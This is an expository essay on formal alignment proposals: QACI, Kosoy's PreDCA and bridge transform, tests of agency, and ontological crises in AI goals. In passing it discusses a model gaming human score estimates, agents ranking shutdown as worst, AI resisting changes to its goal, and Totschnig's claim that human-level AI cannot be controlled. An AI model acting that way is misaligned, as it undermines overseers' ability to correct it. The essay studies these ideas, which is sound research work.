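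The formula also needs Anna to behave sensibly in the hypothetical worlds. The real file contains random data, so if she opens it and finds a clear request in English, she can infer that she is in a hypothetical world. She might then doubt that her answer matters, or wonder what will happen to her at the end of the day. Christiano's 2021 version was meant to avoid this situation, but QACI produces it whenever the file contains a meaningful question.

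Most of all, QACI needs an AI that can reason about the definition, so the hash objection fully applies to it. The formula involves simulated universes and hashes designed to require a lot of computation, and no AI could calculate it. The two sets of observations would help the AI work out where it is and what the formula refers to, but supporters of the approach list two problems they have yet to solve: building an AI that pursues a formal goal in a reasonable amount of time, and keeping an AI from doing irreparable harm before it is capable enough to understand what the goal requires.

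The usual way of training a language model would not solve the first problem. To train a model to pursue the QACI score, engineers would have to score its actions, and nobody can calculate those scores. The engineers could ask people to estimate the scores, but the model might then learn to do whatever gets a high estimate.

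## Can mathematics say which physical things are computers or agents?

QACI finds Anna by locating a block of data, so nobody has to define a human or a computer. A more ambitious approach is to write those definitions mathematically. Given a physical description of the office, one formula would return the computations running there, and another would pick out which of those are *agents*, systems that pursue goals. The AI would then not need labelled photographs of users or laptops.

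The philosopher Hilary Putnam gave a reason to doubt that any formula could do this. In *Representation and Reality* (1988), he argued that an ordinary rock runs every program that takes no input and has a finite number of states. Suppose a program alternates between states A and B, and goes through ABABABA in seven minutes. The rock is never in the same physical state twice, because heat and radiation keep disturbing its molecules. If we call its states in those seven minutes *s*₁ to *s*₇, we can define A as "*s*₁, *s*₃, *s*₅ or *s*₇" and B as "*s*₂, *s*₄ or *s*₆". The rock then goes through ABABABA. In *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?* (1990), John Searle made a similar argument about the wall behind him. He argued that the wall runs the word processor WordStar, because some pattern in the movements of its molecules must match WordStar's structure.

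If they were right, an AI searching the office for a particular program would find it in the furniture, along with emulations of Anna.

David Chalmers (1996) replied in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* that a program also determines what would have happened in other circumstances. A real word processor would have shown a "q" if Anna had pressed that key. Putnam's definitions of A and B cover only the seven states the rock passed through, so they don't imply that the rock would still have gone from A to B if somebody had kicked it.

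Chalmers saw that this requirement is too weak by itself. Suppose the rock contains a "clock", any part that reliably moves through new states, and a "dial", any part that stays in one of many positions. We can match each dial position to a different starting state of the program, and each combination of time and dial position to the state the program would have reached by then. The rock then also has the right counterfactual behaviour, at least for programs that take no input.

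He therefore also required each of a program's variables, such as each letter in a word processor's document, to correspond to its own part of the physical system. These parts must affect each other in the way the program specifies, whatever values they have. A laptop's memory cells do this, but a rock would do it only if millions of its parts happened to interact in exactly the right way.

This is a convincing answer to the claim that a rock runs WordStar, but it leaves some questions open. It needs a definition of "part", because allowing any scattered collection of molecules to count as one might bring back some of the original problem. A rock also still runs trivial programs, such as one with only a single state. And a laptop runs many programs at once, including the logic of its chips, an operating system and perhaps a virtual machine, so there is no single answer to what it is computing.

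### Running a computation and being a computer

Most things that run a computation are not computers in the everyday sense. The mechanical timer on an old washing machine runs a short program, and a person adding up a bill in their head does too. People usually call a device a computer because they can make it run many different computations.

We could also state this with counterfactuals. For each of a very large number of programs, some small change to a laptop, such as different contents on its disk, would make it run that program. No small change would make a rock or a mechanical timer run those programs.

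Like the definitions in words, this one covers too much. It includes the chip in a modern washing machine, and arguably Anna, who can follow written instructions for almost any calculation if she has enough paper. An AI could use such a definition to list candidates, but it would still have to learn from people which of them is "this computer".

### The bridge transform

In late 2021, Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment researcher, and Alexander Appel published infra-Bayesian physicalism, a formal theory of which computations the universe runs. Kosoy gives an overview in the AXRP interview *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022). Kosoy and Appel ask whether the physical world would be different if a program had a different output, whereas Chalmers asks what would happen if the physical system were in a different state.

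*Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, a later article on the framework, gives the example of 7 × 9. If nothing in the universe depends on the answer, the universe does not run this computation. That would mean nobody has ever typed 7 × 9 into a working calculator, worked it out in their head or laid out 63 objects in a 7 by 9 grid.

The *bridge transform* is the mathematical operation for answering such questions. It takes a joint belief about the outputs of programs and the state of the physical world, and produces a belief about which computations the world runs.

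Consider a program that outputs a single bit, 0 or 1, and a lamp that may or may not depend on it. Suppose the AI has the following beliefs:

| | Probability that the lamp is on | Probability that the lamp is off |
|---|---|---|
| If the output is 0 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| If the output is 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Smaller of the two | 0.2 | 0.1 |

The bottom row adds up to 0.3, which measures how much the two cases overlap. The AI's beliefs fit a world where the lamp ignores the program with probability 0.3 and otherwise shows the program's output, but not a world where the lamp ignores the program more often. The bridge transform therefore gives a probability of at most 0.3 that the program isn't running. If the lamp always showed the output, there would be no overlap, and the program would certainly be running. If both cases gave the same probabilities, the overlap would be 1, and the lamp would be no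 evidence that anything runs the program.

This also answers Searle's claim that a wall runs WordStar because some mapping matches the movements of its molecules to the program. If WordStar produced different output, the molecules in the wall would still be where they are. Nobody can choose a convenient mapping afterwards, because the AI's beliefs already specify how the physical world depends on the program. The answer is only as accurate as those beliefs.

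For this to work, the AI must be uncertain about a program's output. If it were already sure that 7 × 9 is 63, it could not sensibly ask how the world would look if the answer were 42. The uncertainty also can't take the form of ordinary probabilities, because the bridge transform would then more or less imply that every program is always running. Kosoy and Appel therefore use *infra-Bayesianism*, in which a belief is a set of probability distributions, none of them more likely than the others. The AI chooses the action whose worst expected result across the set is best.

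The framework is also attractive for an AI that has to find things in the world. An AI that models only its own inputs can describe "all my pixels are black" very briefly, so it may take seriously the hypothesis that throwing a towel over its camera would change the laws of physics. An infra-Bayesian physicalist AI describes the universe from the outside and finds itself in it by working out where its own code is running. In that description the camera is just another complicated object, so a law of physics that depended on its pixels would take a long description.

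### PreDCA

Kosoy's PreDCA uses the bridge transform to find an AI's user without any labelled examples of users. The name stands for precursor detection, classification and assistance. The AI considers many hypotheses about the universe, and does the following for each one:

1. It finds its *precursors*. An agent is a precursor if there is something it could have done that would have stopped the AI from existing.
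2. It classifies the precursors and decides which of them are human. If some precursors are clearly not humans, animals or earlier AIs, it discards the hypothesis as a likely hostile simulation.
3. It infers the humans' utility functions from what they did.
4. It acts to satisfy a combination of those utility functions.

Anna is a precursor because she could have decided not to switch the AI on. Her cat is one too if it could have chewed through the power cable, and so are any distant aliens who could have invaded the Earth in time to stop the AI. Someone whose existence depends on what the AI does can't be a precursor, so the AI has no reason to create new people, as with Hibbard's fixed list. It also gains nothing by changing what Anna wants, because it serves what she wanted before it existed.

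Kosoy herself pointed out a gap in the definition. If a hypothesis implies that Anna was certain to switch the AI on, then "Anna doesn't switch it on" contradicts the hypothesis, and the calculation has no meaningful result. Anna might then not count as a precursor. Kosoy suggested also considering vaguer versions of the hypothesis, which leave open what Anna does.

To find agents at all, the AI needs a measure of agency. Kosoy compares a program with random *policies*, where a policy is a complete rule for choosing actions. For a program *G* and a utility function *U*:

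*g*(*G* | *U*) = −log₂ *P*(a random policy does at least as well as *G* on *U*)

Suppose Anna makes ten left-or-right choices on her way through the building, and only one of the 1,024 possible routes leads to a cup of tea. If she gets the tea, only 1 in 1,024 random policies does as well, so *g* is 10 bits.

If the AI used only *g*, everything would count as an agent. Even a table would have a very high *g* for the goal of being exactly the table it is. The AI therefore subtracts *K*(*U*), the length of the shortest description of the utility function, and treats the utility function's probability as proportional to 2^(*g* − *K*(*U*)). If "gets tea" takes 6 bits to describe, it scores 10 − 6 = 4. "Takes exactly these ten turns" also has a *g* of 10 bits, but if it takes 10 bits to describe, it scores 0. The AI would then consider it 16 times more likely that Anna wants tea than that she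 wants to take exactly those turns.

This method also doesn't lead to the absurd conclusion that Anna hates tea but always fails to avoid it. If she hated tea, every random policy would do at least as well as she did, and *g* would be 0. So the formula assumes that agents are better than chance at getting what they want, which is a normative assumption of the kind that Armstrong and Mindermann showed to be necessary.

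One reader noticed that the penalty for complexity might stop working over a long record of behaviour. If a random policy is a series of coin flips, each new left-or-right choice adds a bit to *g* for the utility function "does exactly what this brain would do", while the function's description stays the same length. After enough choices, that function would score higher than any ordinary goal. Kosoy and Appel suggest drawing random policies from a distribution that favours simple ones. This should help, because a random policy then has some chance of being the brain's own policy, and that chance doesn't shrink as the record gets longer.

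### Which precursors are human?

The classification step requires the AI to distinguish humans from other agents, which is part of what the mathematics was supposed to achieve. Kosoy proposed doing this with the agency measure, estimates of each precursor's computing power and a very rough model of humans from neuroscience. She also said she had no concrete plan for a good enough classifier, because it would need knowledge from outside computer science.

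She later suggested identifying the user by closeness to the AI, based on two measurements. The first is how much information about a random action by the AI would reach each precursor. Anna can see every symbol on the screen, so she would receive nearly all of it. The second is how much information about a random action by the precursor would reach the AI's sensors. The user is the precursor with the tightest loop of information to and from the AI. In a further version, any precursor whose loop is tight enough counts as a user, and the AI discards any hypothesis that has no user or more than one.

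This would probably exclude the cat and the aliens, but it might not exclude other software. Suppose an older AI assistant on Anna's laptop reads everything the new AI writes, replies faster than she does and could have blocked the new AI's installation. The assistant is then a precursor with a tighter loop than hers. The new AI would either treat the assistant as its user or find two users and discard a true hypothesis. To prevent this, someone has to tell the AI that assistants don't count, which requires saying what a human is, or at least what an assistant is.

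### The published critique and Kosoy's answers

*A short critique of Vanessa Kosoy's PreDCA* argues that even a model from cognitive science might not be enough for the classification step. The model could describe only how humans compute, not what they are made of, because a physical description would first require ontology identification. An impostor in a hostile simulation could then be as similar to a human as it needed to be to pass. Kosoy replied that she no longer thought a model of human cognition was necessary, because the test of closeness could replace it. A simulation that fooled the AI would have to include Anna responding to the AI, so their interaction would be no less close.

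The critic suggested that a simulator might delay some signals very slightly in places the AI could not check. Kosoy answered that a small delay would not take Anna past the threshold. Kosoy was more concerned about a simulation whose copy of Anna was too crude to register as an agent. She hopes eventually to prove that the system is immune to every attack, as cryptographers have done for some protocols under certain assumptions. At the time of the exchange, she had only informal arguments.

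The critique also claims that the bridge transform detects whether the world contains information about a program's output, not whether the program is running. Suppose one program searches for a contradiction in a mathematical theory, another searches for a proof that the theory has none, and we know that exactly one of them will succeed. The output of either program then reveals the output of the other. If the universe runs only one of them, changing the other's output would still change the world, so the transform would count both as running.

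Kosoy accepts this description but doesn't think it is harmful. She is happy to count two equivalent programs as the same person. The critic then imagined a program that simulates a human, gives them an electric shock if it finds a contradiction, and outputs whether they scream. Its output carries the same information as a plain search for a contradiction. Does a computer that runs the plain search therefore contain a suffering human? Kosoy said it doesn't, because a real or simulated human would involve many other computations, such as everything else the human did in the room, and the world would contain information about those too. This seems a good answer for anything as complicated as a person, but it works less well for a program whose only notable feature is one bit of output.

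The critic's broader objection was that PreDCA relies entirely on one formal definition of what people want, which might preserve the odd habits of our civilisation along with its values. Kosoy did not consider this kind of lock-in a meaningful concern. The critic understood her to mean that the AI should satisfy people's current preferences, which can include the long-term flourishing of humanity. However, she had listed a related weakness herself: once the AI is confident that it has found its users, it will defer to them only as far as the utility function it has inferred for them requires.

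### A universe in which more is always better

The most serious problem with the original framework is the *monotonicity principle*, under which an agent can never prefer that the universe runs fewer computations.

Suppose an agent cares only about two experiences, being in a red room and being in a green room. The universe may run the computation for either experience, both or neither. Under the principle, the agent must rank neither as the worst case and both as the best, however unpleasant the green room is. An agent that cares only about its own experiences must rank death as the worst possible outcome, which would be a bad feature in an AI that people may want to shut down. For an agent that cares about everyone, adding a separate world can never make things worse, even if that world is full of misery.

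The principle follows from a limit on the bridge transform. The transform can establish that a program is running, but never that it isn't, because a closer look at the world could always reveal something that depends on the program. An AI that plans for the worst case and wants a certain computation not to run must therefore assume that the computation is already running, so it sees no benefit in preventing it.

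Most people think some lives are worse than nothing, so PreDCA could not represent their values correctly. Kosoy said she didn't know how to model humans in this framework, and that every solution she knew of required accepting something philosophically strange. According to the critique, the framework also has no well-defined count of how many times a computation runs. Many people would say that a thousand people in pain is worse than one, but the framework could not count the thousand if they were exact copies.

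*Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* removes the monotonicity principle by using a *conservative bridge transform*, which Kosoy also devised. The original transform allows for any number of extra computations, but the conservative one starts from the possibilities in which the fewest run. An AI can then believe that a program isn't running, so it can have a reason to prevent the program from running.

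With the old transform, ruling out some possibilities about programs and physics never adds new possibilities about which computations run. The new transform loses this useful property. The article gives a counterexample with one possible physical state and two possible outputs of a program. An AI that knows nothing about the output concludes with confidence that physics has no connection with the program. If it then rules out one of the outputs, it concludes that the program is running, which it had excluded before.

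Kosoy and Appel had considered a similar way to avoid monotonicity in their original article, but rejected it because they expected that losing monotonicity would interfere with learning. Nobody has yet shown whether it does. According to the later article, the framework's biggest remaining gap is the lack of a theory of learning, so there is no proof that an agent of this kind would learn to act well in an unfamiliar world. Until such a proof exists, the framework defines what it would mean for an AI to find an agent in the universe, but does not give an AI a method for doing so.

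### Other tests of agency

Other researchers have proposed tests of agency that don't require a theory of everything the universe computes. *Agents and Devices* (Laurent Orseau, Simon McGregor McGill and Shane Legg, 2018) turns Dennett's intentional stance into a calculation. It describes a *device* by a rule that connects its inputs to its outputs, and an *agent* by a goal it tries to achieve. An observer works out how well each kind of description predicts a system's behaviour, then uses Bayes' rule to calculate the probability that the system is an agent. The paper illustrates the method with objects moving around a simple grid.

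*Discovering Agents* (Kenton et al., 2022) defines agents as systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions affected the world differently. A rock may happen to be the right size to block a pipe, but it would not grow if the pipe were wider. If somebody swaps the hot and cold taps in the office kitchen, Anna will scald her hand once and then use the other tap.

Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2026), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, object to judging agency by behaviour alone, because very different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour. They sort systems into three classes by how they process information:

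- *Class I* systems react to their current input and have no memory.
- *Class II* systems have an internal state, so past inputs affect their response, but the rule they follow is fixed.
- *Class III* systems change the rule itself as a result of their own activity. If *T*ₜ is the rule at time *t* and *R*ₜ is the response, the next rule is *T*ₜ₊₁ = *G*(*T*ₜ, *R*ₜ), where *G* describes how the system adapts.

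They argue that only Class III systems can be agents, although being in Class III does not make something an agent.

The table applies these tests and Kosoy's measure to three familiar things.

| Test | Thermostat | Laptop | Person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kosoy's measure | A few bits, if simple policies are common | Low with a word processor, high with a strong chess program | High |
| Orseau and colleagues | Probably a device | A device with a word processor, an agent with a chess program | Agent |
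| Kenton and colleagues | Not an agent by itself | An agent only if its software adapts | Agent |
| Kagan and colleagues | Class I or II | Class II, or III if it runs a program that learns | Class III |

A thermostat is hard to classify because its score on Kosoy's measure depends on the distribution of policies it is compared with. If it makes one correct on-or-off choice every hour, coin flips would match it for a whole day once in 2^24 (about 17 million) attempts, so the measure would give it 24 more bits each day. With a distribution that favours simple policies, "heat when cold" comes up often, and the score stays at a few bits however long the thermostat runs.

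To apply the test by Kenton and colleagues, we could rewire the thermostat so that its "on" signal cools the room. The thermostat would still send that signal in cold weather, so it fails the test. But its manufacturer would have designed it differently if the wiring had been different, so a system that includes the manufacturer passes.

Kagan and colleagues list classical on/off thermostats in Class I and "bang-bang" thermostats in Class II, although "bang-bang" also means switching fully on or off. The difference may be memory. A thermostat that switches on below 19 degrees and off above 21 has to store whether it was already on, because at 20 degrees it stays in its previous state. The thermostat in their simulation doesn't help settle this, because an external timer switches it regardless of its input.

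The line between Class II and Class III also depends on how we describe the system. Kagan and colleagues simulate an example of Class III, an adaptive *memristor*, which is an electrical component whose resistance depends on the current that has passed through it. Two slowly changing quantities adjust its sensitivity, and they treat these quantities as part of its rule. We could also treat them as part of its internal state. The component would then be in Class II, because the equations that govern these quantities never change. A laptop that runs a learning program raises the same question, because its processor follows fixed rules while the program's parameters change. Kagan and colleagues reject the view that agency depends on an observer's frame of reference, but their classes seem to depend on one.

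A laptop's results on the four tests depend on its software because the agent, if there is one, is the program. This suits Kosoy's approach, which looks for agents among computations. But a laptop running a capable AI system may pass all four tests, so they may not distinguish the person at the computer from the computer itself.

In the office, the tests would usefully rule some things out. A mannequin does nothing, so it fails all of them. A script that types the same commands every morning would fail the test by Kenton and colleagues, because it would carry on typing if the commands stopped having any effect. Anna would pass every test, but so would her cat and a brain emulation of Anna, which would respond to changes as she does.

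## Does the goal keep its meaning when the world model changes?

Even if the engineers have connected the AI's goal to the right human and the right computer, the AI keeps learning, and its improved world model may no longer contain the terms they used to state the goal. This is called an *ontological crisis*. The diamond maximiser has one when it discovers protons, but an office AI can have one without discovering new physics. For example, it may start with a model in which its user, Anna, is either present or absent, and later learn that she sometimes works from another city.

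*Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (Peter de Blanc, 2011) describes an agent that has to keep a region of space at a certain temperature. Its programmers defined temperature by the movement of atoms. The agent then adopts quantum physics, and its new model may not include atoms. A goal defined only by the agent's own inputs would avoid this problem, but de Blanc wants agents to have goals about the world.

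### Translating a goal between models

De Blanc's own method translates the goal. He considers models with a finite number of hidden states. The current state and the agent's action determine the probabilities of the next state, and each state determines the probabilities of what the agent observes.

He looks for a map φ from the new model's states to the old model's. The map can be probabilistic, so a new state might correspond 70% to one old state and 30% to another. A second map, ψ, goes the other way. The agent can then make each prediction in two ways. It can use the new model directly, or it can translate the new state into the old model, let the old model predict, and translate the result back. The best maps are those for which the two predictions agree most closely, and the same test applies in the other direction. In symbols, φ and ψ should minimise:

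Σ [*D*(*T*₁ ‖ ψ*T*₀φ) + *D*(*T*₀ ‖ φ*T*₁ψ)] + *D*(*A*₁ ‖ *A*₀φ) + *D*(*A*₀ ‖ *A*₁ψ)

Here *T*₀ and *T*₁ are the probabilities of moving between states in the old and new models, and the sum is over all possible actions. *A*₀ and *A*₁ are the probabilities of each observation. *D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how badly the second set of probabilities approximates the first. Once the agent has φ, the utility of a new state is the average utility of the old states it maps to.

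De Blanc tried this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four squares and wants to stand at the right-hand end. The agent then learns that the corridor has five squares. The best result from ten runs matched each end of the old corridor to the same end of the new one, and matched the new middle square to the two old middle squares with probabilities of 0.503 and 0.496. The right-hand square therefore kept its utility of 1 and every other square got 0, as most people would expect.

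The split did no harm there, because both of the old middle squares were worth 0. A split matters when one of the old states is valuable. Suppose the office AI has an urgent message for Anna. Under its goal, delivering the message is worth 1 if she is present and 0 if she is absent. One sensor detects typing and another detects a face at the desk. In the old model, each sensor fires 90% of the time when she is present and 10% when she is absent, independently of the other.

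The new model has three states: at the desk, remote and away. The sensors respond to "at the desk" as they did to "present" in the old model, and to "away" as they did to "absent". When Anna is remote, the typing sensor fires 90% of the time and the face sensor 10%. Let *q* be the probability that φ maps "remote" to "present". The old model then predicts that each sensor will fire with probability 0.9*q* + 0.1(1 − *q*), which matches the typing sensor only if *q* is 1 and the face sensor only if *q* is 0. If the AI has both sensors, no value of *q* fits, and the divergence is smallest at *q* = 0.5.

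| Sensors the AI has | Best value of *q* | Utility of reaching Anna remotely |
|---|---|---|
| Typing only | 1 | 1 |
| Face only | 0 | 0 |
| Both | 0.5 | 0.5 |

So whether a remote user counts as present depends on which sensors are installed. The calculation leaves out how the states change over time. Including that could change *q*, but only to reflect how a remote user behaves. An AI with both sensors would rather wait for a 60% chance that Anna comes to her desk, which is worth 0.6, than reach her now on a video call, which is worth 0.5. Nobody chose that preference, and although the engineers presumably wanted her to get the message, the method never uses that fact.

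De Blanc calls his method ad hoc and says it would take too much computation for large models. The translators that Jha and colleagues trained between language models do something similar on a far larger scale. The natural latent theorem also gives some reason to expect that a better model will still determine many of the old concepts. But the language models learned from similar text, so their agreement is weak evidence about a new model with categories the old one lacked.

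A slightly wrong translation may be worse than a useless one. *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents* (Rao Pärnpuu, 2016) reproduces a table in which Armstrong ranked the possible results of an ontological crisis by danger. He rated the danger low if the crisis scrambles the goal so thoroughly that nothing the AI does affects its score. The most dangerous result, in his view, is a crisis that adds a lot of noise to the goal, because people would find the change difficult to detect.

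### Several kinds of change

Pärnpuu's work, a master's thesis at the University of Tartu, argues that researchers have treated several problems of very different difficulty as one.

The easiest changes to handle add finer detail. Physicists can connect heat to the motion of molecules with a *bridge law*, a rule that links a term in one theory to a term in another. An AI that knew the rule could keep a goal about heat. Other changes in detail are harder because the old term has no exact match. Newton and Einstein both wrote about mass, but Pärnpuu agrees with the philosopher Paul Feyerabend that their concepts have no logical relation. An AI would have to understand both theories to decide what a goal about mass should now mean.

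Categories can also merge. Suppose the office AI has separate entries for a user who logs in from the office and a stranger who logs in at night from abroad, and then learns that both are Anna. If its goal was to obey the first and ignore the second, it should now obey her in both cases, because the old model was mistaken. Averaging the two old utilities would be absurd. Pain requires a different sort of merger. Two people who burn their hands have different patterns of brain activity, but an AI that models both brains in detail would still have to recognise that both are in pain. Pärnpuu doubts that bridge laws are enough here, since many different physical states can produce the same mental state.

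Some categories in an old world model have no counterpart in the new one. In Pärnpuu's example, medieval engineers build an AI to eradicate disease and give it a model in which witches cause disease. It kills witches until it notices that people are still falling ill. Nothing in modern medicine corresponds to a witch, so translating "witch" into the new model won't help. But the AI can look for the real causes because it still has the goal of reducing disease, which an AI built only to eliminate witches would lack.

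A world model can also grow without changing its old categories. Pärnpuu imagines an AI that drives people to work because this helps the economy. When it learns astronomy, one person's commute looks negligible beside the whole universe, and the AI might stop driving people. In this case it should ignore what it has learned, but a language program that discovers punctuation should use the discovery, because it helps the program do its job. Pärnpuu suggests that the AI keep whichever model gives it the higher success rate. This seems risky, since one interpretation of a goal can score higher just because it is easier to satisfy.

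### Is "human" like "water" or like "planet"?

People's words have kept their meaning through many changes of theory. Saul Kripke, in *Naming and Necessity*, and Hilary Putnam, in "The Meaning of 'Meaning'" (1975), explained how this is possible. On their account, people who pointed at rivers and rain in 1700 and said "water" were already referring to H₂O, although nobody knew the chemistry, because the word applied to whatever had the same underlying nature as the samples. Putnam imagined a distant planet with a liquid that looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical formula. He argued that the word "water", as people used it in 1700, would not apply to that liquid, even though they could not have told the two apart.

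If the AI's concepts worked like this, many ontological crises would be harmless. A goal about water would have been about H₂O all along, so an AI that studied chemistry would only learn more about what it was already pursuing.

For other words, new discoveries have left people to choose what the word covers. "Jade" turned out to refer to two different minerals, and people kept using it for both. Ancient astronomers counted the Sun and the Moon as planets. In 2006, after the discovery of more bodies like Pluto, the International Astronomical Union voted for a definition that requires a planet to have cleared its orbit of other material, which excluded Pluto. The astronomers knew the relevant facts about Pluto before they voted, but those facts didn't settle which definition to choose.

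Like "water," the word "human" keeps referring to the same thing when scientists learn more about existing humans. It referred to the same species before and after the discovery of DNA. An AI that learns that Anna's body contains trillions of bacteria has no reason to conclude that she isn't human.

New cases can make it unclear what counts as a human, as they did with "planet." Pärnpuu describes an AI that looks after human health and defines a human as a biological organism with certain body parts and a certain kind of DNA. People then begin to replace limbs, organs and parts of their brains with machinery. A surgical AI that kept to the old definition could seriously harm these patients. Shared ancestry doesn't settle how much of their body a person can replace and still count as human.

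"Computer" is much less like "water". Until about the middle of the twentieth century, the word usually meant a person who did calculations for a living. An AI built in 1900 to look after computers would have cared for office workers, and no discovery about their underlying nature would have led it to care for laptops. Putnam thought that words for artefacts can work like "water". If pencils turned out to be living organisms, he argued, we would say that pencils are alive, not that there are no pencils. This seems right, but it is about things that people already call pencils, and it doesn't tell us which new inventions a word should cover.

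### An emulation and a virtual machine

Suppose somebody makes a brain emulation of Anna, and it starts sending requests to the AI. If "human" works like "water", the emulation isn't human, because it has no cells and no parents, just as Putnam's liquid isn't water even if it tastes like water. But if the AI's instruction uses "person" in the moral sense, for anything whose wishes count, the emulation may be a person.

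It is clearer that the emulation is not a computer. It is a program that runs on one, and it could work through another program's instructions only as Anna could with a pencil and paper. But the emulation may be a person as well as software. In all the AI's training data, people and software were always separate, so no example showed what to do with something that is both. If Anna asks the AI to delete old files to free some space, and the emulation is among them, the AI may treat it as just another large file.

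Suppose the AI's goal is to keep "this computer" running, and its model at first contains a single box under the desk. It later learns that the box only displays a virtual machine on a distant server, and that the operators move the virtual machine to new hardware every few weeks. Each time the engineers pointed at the screen and said "this computer", they were pointing at the box, and in a sense at the server and the virtual machine too. Philosophers call this the *qua problem*. A sample belongs to many kinds at once, so pointing at it doesn't determine which kind the speaker means. If the AI settled on the server, it would keep that server running even after Anna's files had moved elsewhere.

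Anna wants her files and programs, so her purposes settle that case. They help less if the operators copy the virtual machine and run both copies. Either copy could equally be the computer the engineers meant, so somebody has to decide which one the AI should protect.

### When the features come apart

In *Concept Extrapolation*, Franklin, Gorman and colleagues (2023) use the term *model splintering* for changes that make it unclear how an old concept applies. They argue that every human concept outside mathematics is a collection of correlated features. Death used to mean that the heart had stopped, which was easy to check and always accompanied the other signs of death. Then surgeons learned to stop a heart and restart it. A police AI that still used the old concept would arrest heart transplant surgeons for killing their patients.

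The old cases can't prevent this. Suppose the AI scores death as α*H* + (1 − α)*B*, where *H* is 1 if the heart has stopped, *B* is 1 if the brain has permanently stopped, and each is 0 otherwise. In the old cases *H* and *B* are always equal, so every value of α gives the same score. For a transplant patient during the operation, *H* is 1 and *B* is 0, so the score is α, which the old cases don't determine.

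This account of concepts can be combined with Kripke's and Putnam's, although they seem incompatible. The features of a human occur together because they share a cause, human ancestry and development. They stop occurring together when technology produces only some of them in another way, as it would with an emulation.

*Concept extrapolation* means extending a concept to a new situation while preserving as much of its meaning as possible. In AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), Armstrong, one of Franklin's co-authors, gives the example of the ether, a substance physicists once thought carried light. When they gave it up, not all the physics they had based on it became wrong, but they had to find a new framework and extend the old results into it.

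The main experiment used CoinRun, the game in which agents learned to run to the right-hand wall instead of the coin. The *CoinRun* paper tested an algorithm called ACE, which lets an agent collect images from 50 levels with the coin in a random place, without information about reward. ACE compared these images with the training levels and produced two candidate goals, which corresponded to getting the coin and reaching the wall. One version of the agent pursued the average of the two. For another, a human chose between the goals after looking at one picture of success under each, and the agent then trained on the chosen goal for 100,000 steps.

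| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Fixed rule that always moves right | 55.50% |
| Standard trained agent | 59.13% |
| ACE, average of both goals | 65.42% |
| ACE, after a human chose a goal | 71.70% |

A single choice by a human improved the result by about six percentage points. In one level, the standard agent avoided some monsters, while the ACE agent jumped straight to the coin, since the level ends there. The results are encouraging, but they come from the company that owns the algorithm, and the best agent still missed the coin in more than a quarter of the levels.

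The experiment also tests only part of the problem. The coin and the wall were visible from the start, and only their positions changed. An AI that discovers virtual machines has to handle a new category. One critic of the idea of splintering wanted to treat these cases separately, because engineers would prevent them in different ways. They could train an AI in more varied surroundings to prepare it for coins in unfamiliar places, but a change in the model's categories might require a different design. Once either has happened, the AI can respond in much the same way, by noticing that its goal can now be read in several ways and then asking or acting cautiously.

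### Who should choose the extension?

No algorithm could have worked out from the training levels that the coin was the right goal. The same problem arises in a related image test, where every smiling face in the labelled pictures has the word "HAPPY" written on it and every other face has "SAD". A classifier might learn to read either the faces or the words. Which of these is a mistake depends on whether the engineers wanted to detect emotions or extract text. The pictures fit both aims equally well, so only the engineers can say which one they had.

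In that test the engineers know the answer but haven't told the system, whereas in other cases nobody has an answer yet. When aeroplanes arrived, people had to decide whether a pilot needed permission from every landowner along the route. Kaj Sotala guesses that they decided by consulting values they already had: a plane at a good height doesn't harm the landowner, flying would be almost impossible if everyone had to agree, and a ban would have been hard to enforce before radar. A reader pointed out that countries, by contrast, did claim the air above their territory. So people extended the idea of owning land in two different ways, and the physics of flight didn't require either.

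Sotala hopes an AI could do something similar by choosing whichever new classification best serves the values it had under its old model. He accepts that this depends on giving the AI the right values at the start, while its model is still poor. The approach also can't help with cases the old values don't cover, which may include emulations.

The opposing view is that these choices are value judgements, so humans must make them. Some answers are still better than others. However people extend the concept of happiness, a statue of a smiling man shouldn't count as happy. But whether a being with no continuous sense of self could be happy may be something for people to decide, not a fact for an AI to discover. Giving the AI today's definition wouldn't avoid the choice, because the meanings of our words will probably change, as they have since Homer's time. If Homer had built an AI and told it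 to increase people's honour, we would now be glad if he had also told it how to handle changes in what "honour" means.

This view seems right about emulations and copies of a virtual machine. It applies less to remote users, because almost everyone would agree that Anna is still Anna on a video call, and an AI that knows people well should be able to predict their answer without asking.

### Would the AI keep its goal at all?

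So far, we have assumed that the AI wants to preserve its goal and only needs to work out how. Totschnig (2020) argues in *Fully Autonomous AI* that a sufficiently general AI may change its final goal as it comes to understand the world.

He is replying to an argument by Bostrom, Yudkowsky and others that a rational agent has reason to keep its final goal. The agent judges every action by its current goal, including whether to change that goal. An AI that wants paper clips can predict that there would be fewer paper clips if it stopped wanting them, so it refuses to change its goal. Humans do sometimes give up one life's purpose for another, but supporters of the argument reply that evolution left us with a jumble of competing motives and no final goal in the strict sense.

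Totschnig's first objection is that the meaning of a goal can become unclear. Once the AI has used up all the paper and everybody who might clip it, a bent piece of wire may no longer count as a paper clip, and the AI would have to settle this to know whether to fill the universe with them. A technical specification wouldn't remove the difficulty, because technical terms depend on theories too. The definition of a metre, for example, mentions light, a vacuum and a second. Someone who received an old instruction about phlogiston, a substance that chemists once thought burning things gave off, would have to decide whether to read it as the writer understood it or as the writer would have understood it with a knowledge of modern chemistry. On the first reading, the instruction is impossible to follow. An AI could therefore keep the same words as its goal and still do something that nobody expected.

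His second objection is that an AI with a general understanding of the world would also understand what goals are. It would know that a goal has force only if some value supports it, so it would adopt only goals it considered valid. He concludes that we needn't fear an AI that turns everything into paper clips, but also that we can't hope to keep a human-level AI under our control.

Totschnig's second objection is the weaker one. It depends on the AI caring whether its goal is valid, and he doesn't show that every general intelligence would. An AI may understand that people consider its goal unjustified and still not care, just as it can know what its programmers meant without being motivated to do it.

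The first objection is much stronger, but it doesn't show that the AI is free to choose its own goal. Engineers could specify how the AI should reinterpret its instructions, for example by asking what the instructions' authors would have meant if they had known more. The AI will also need to interpret the terms in that rule, such as "authors".

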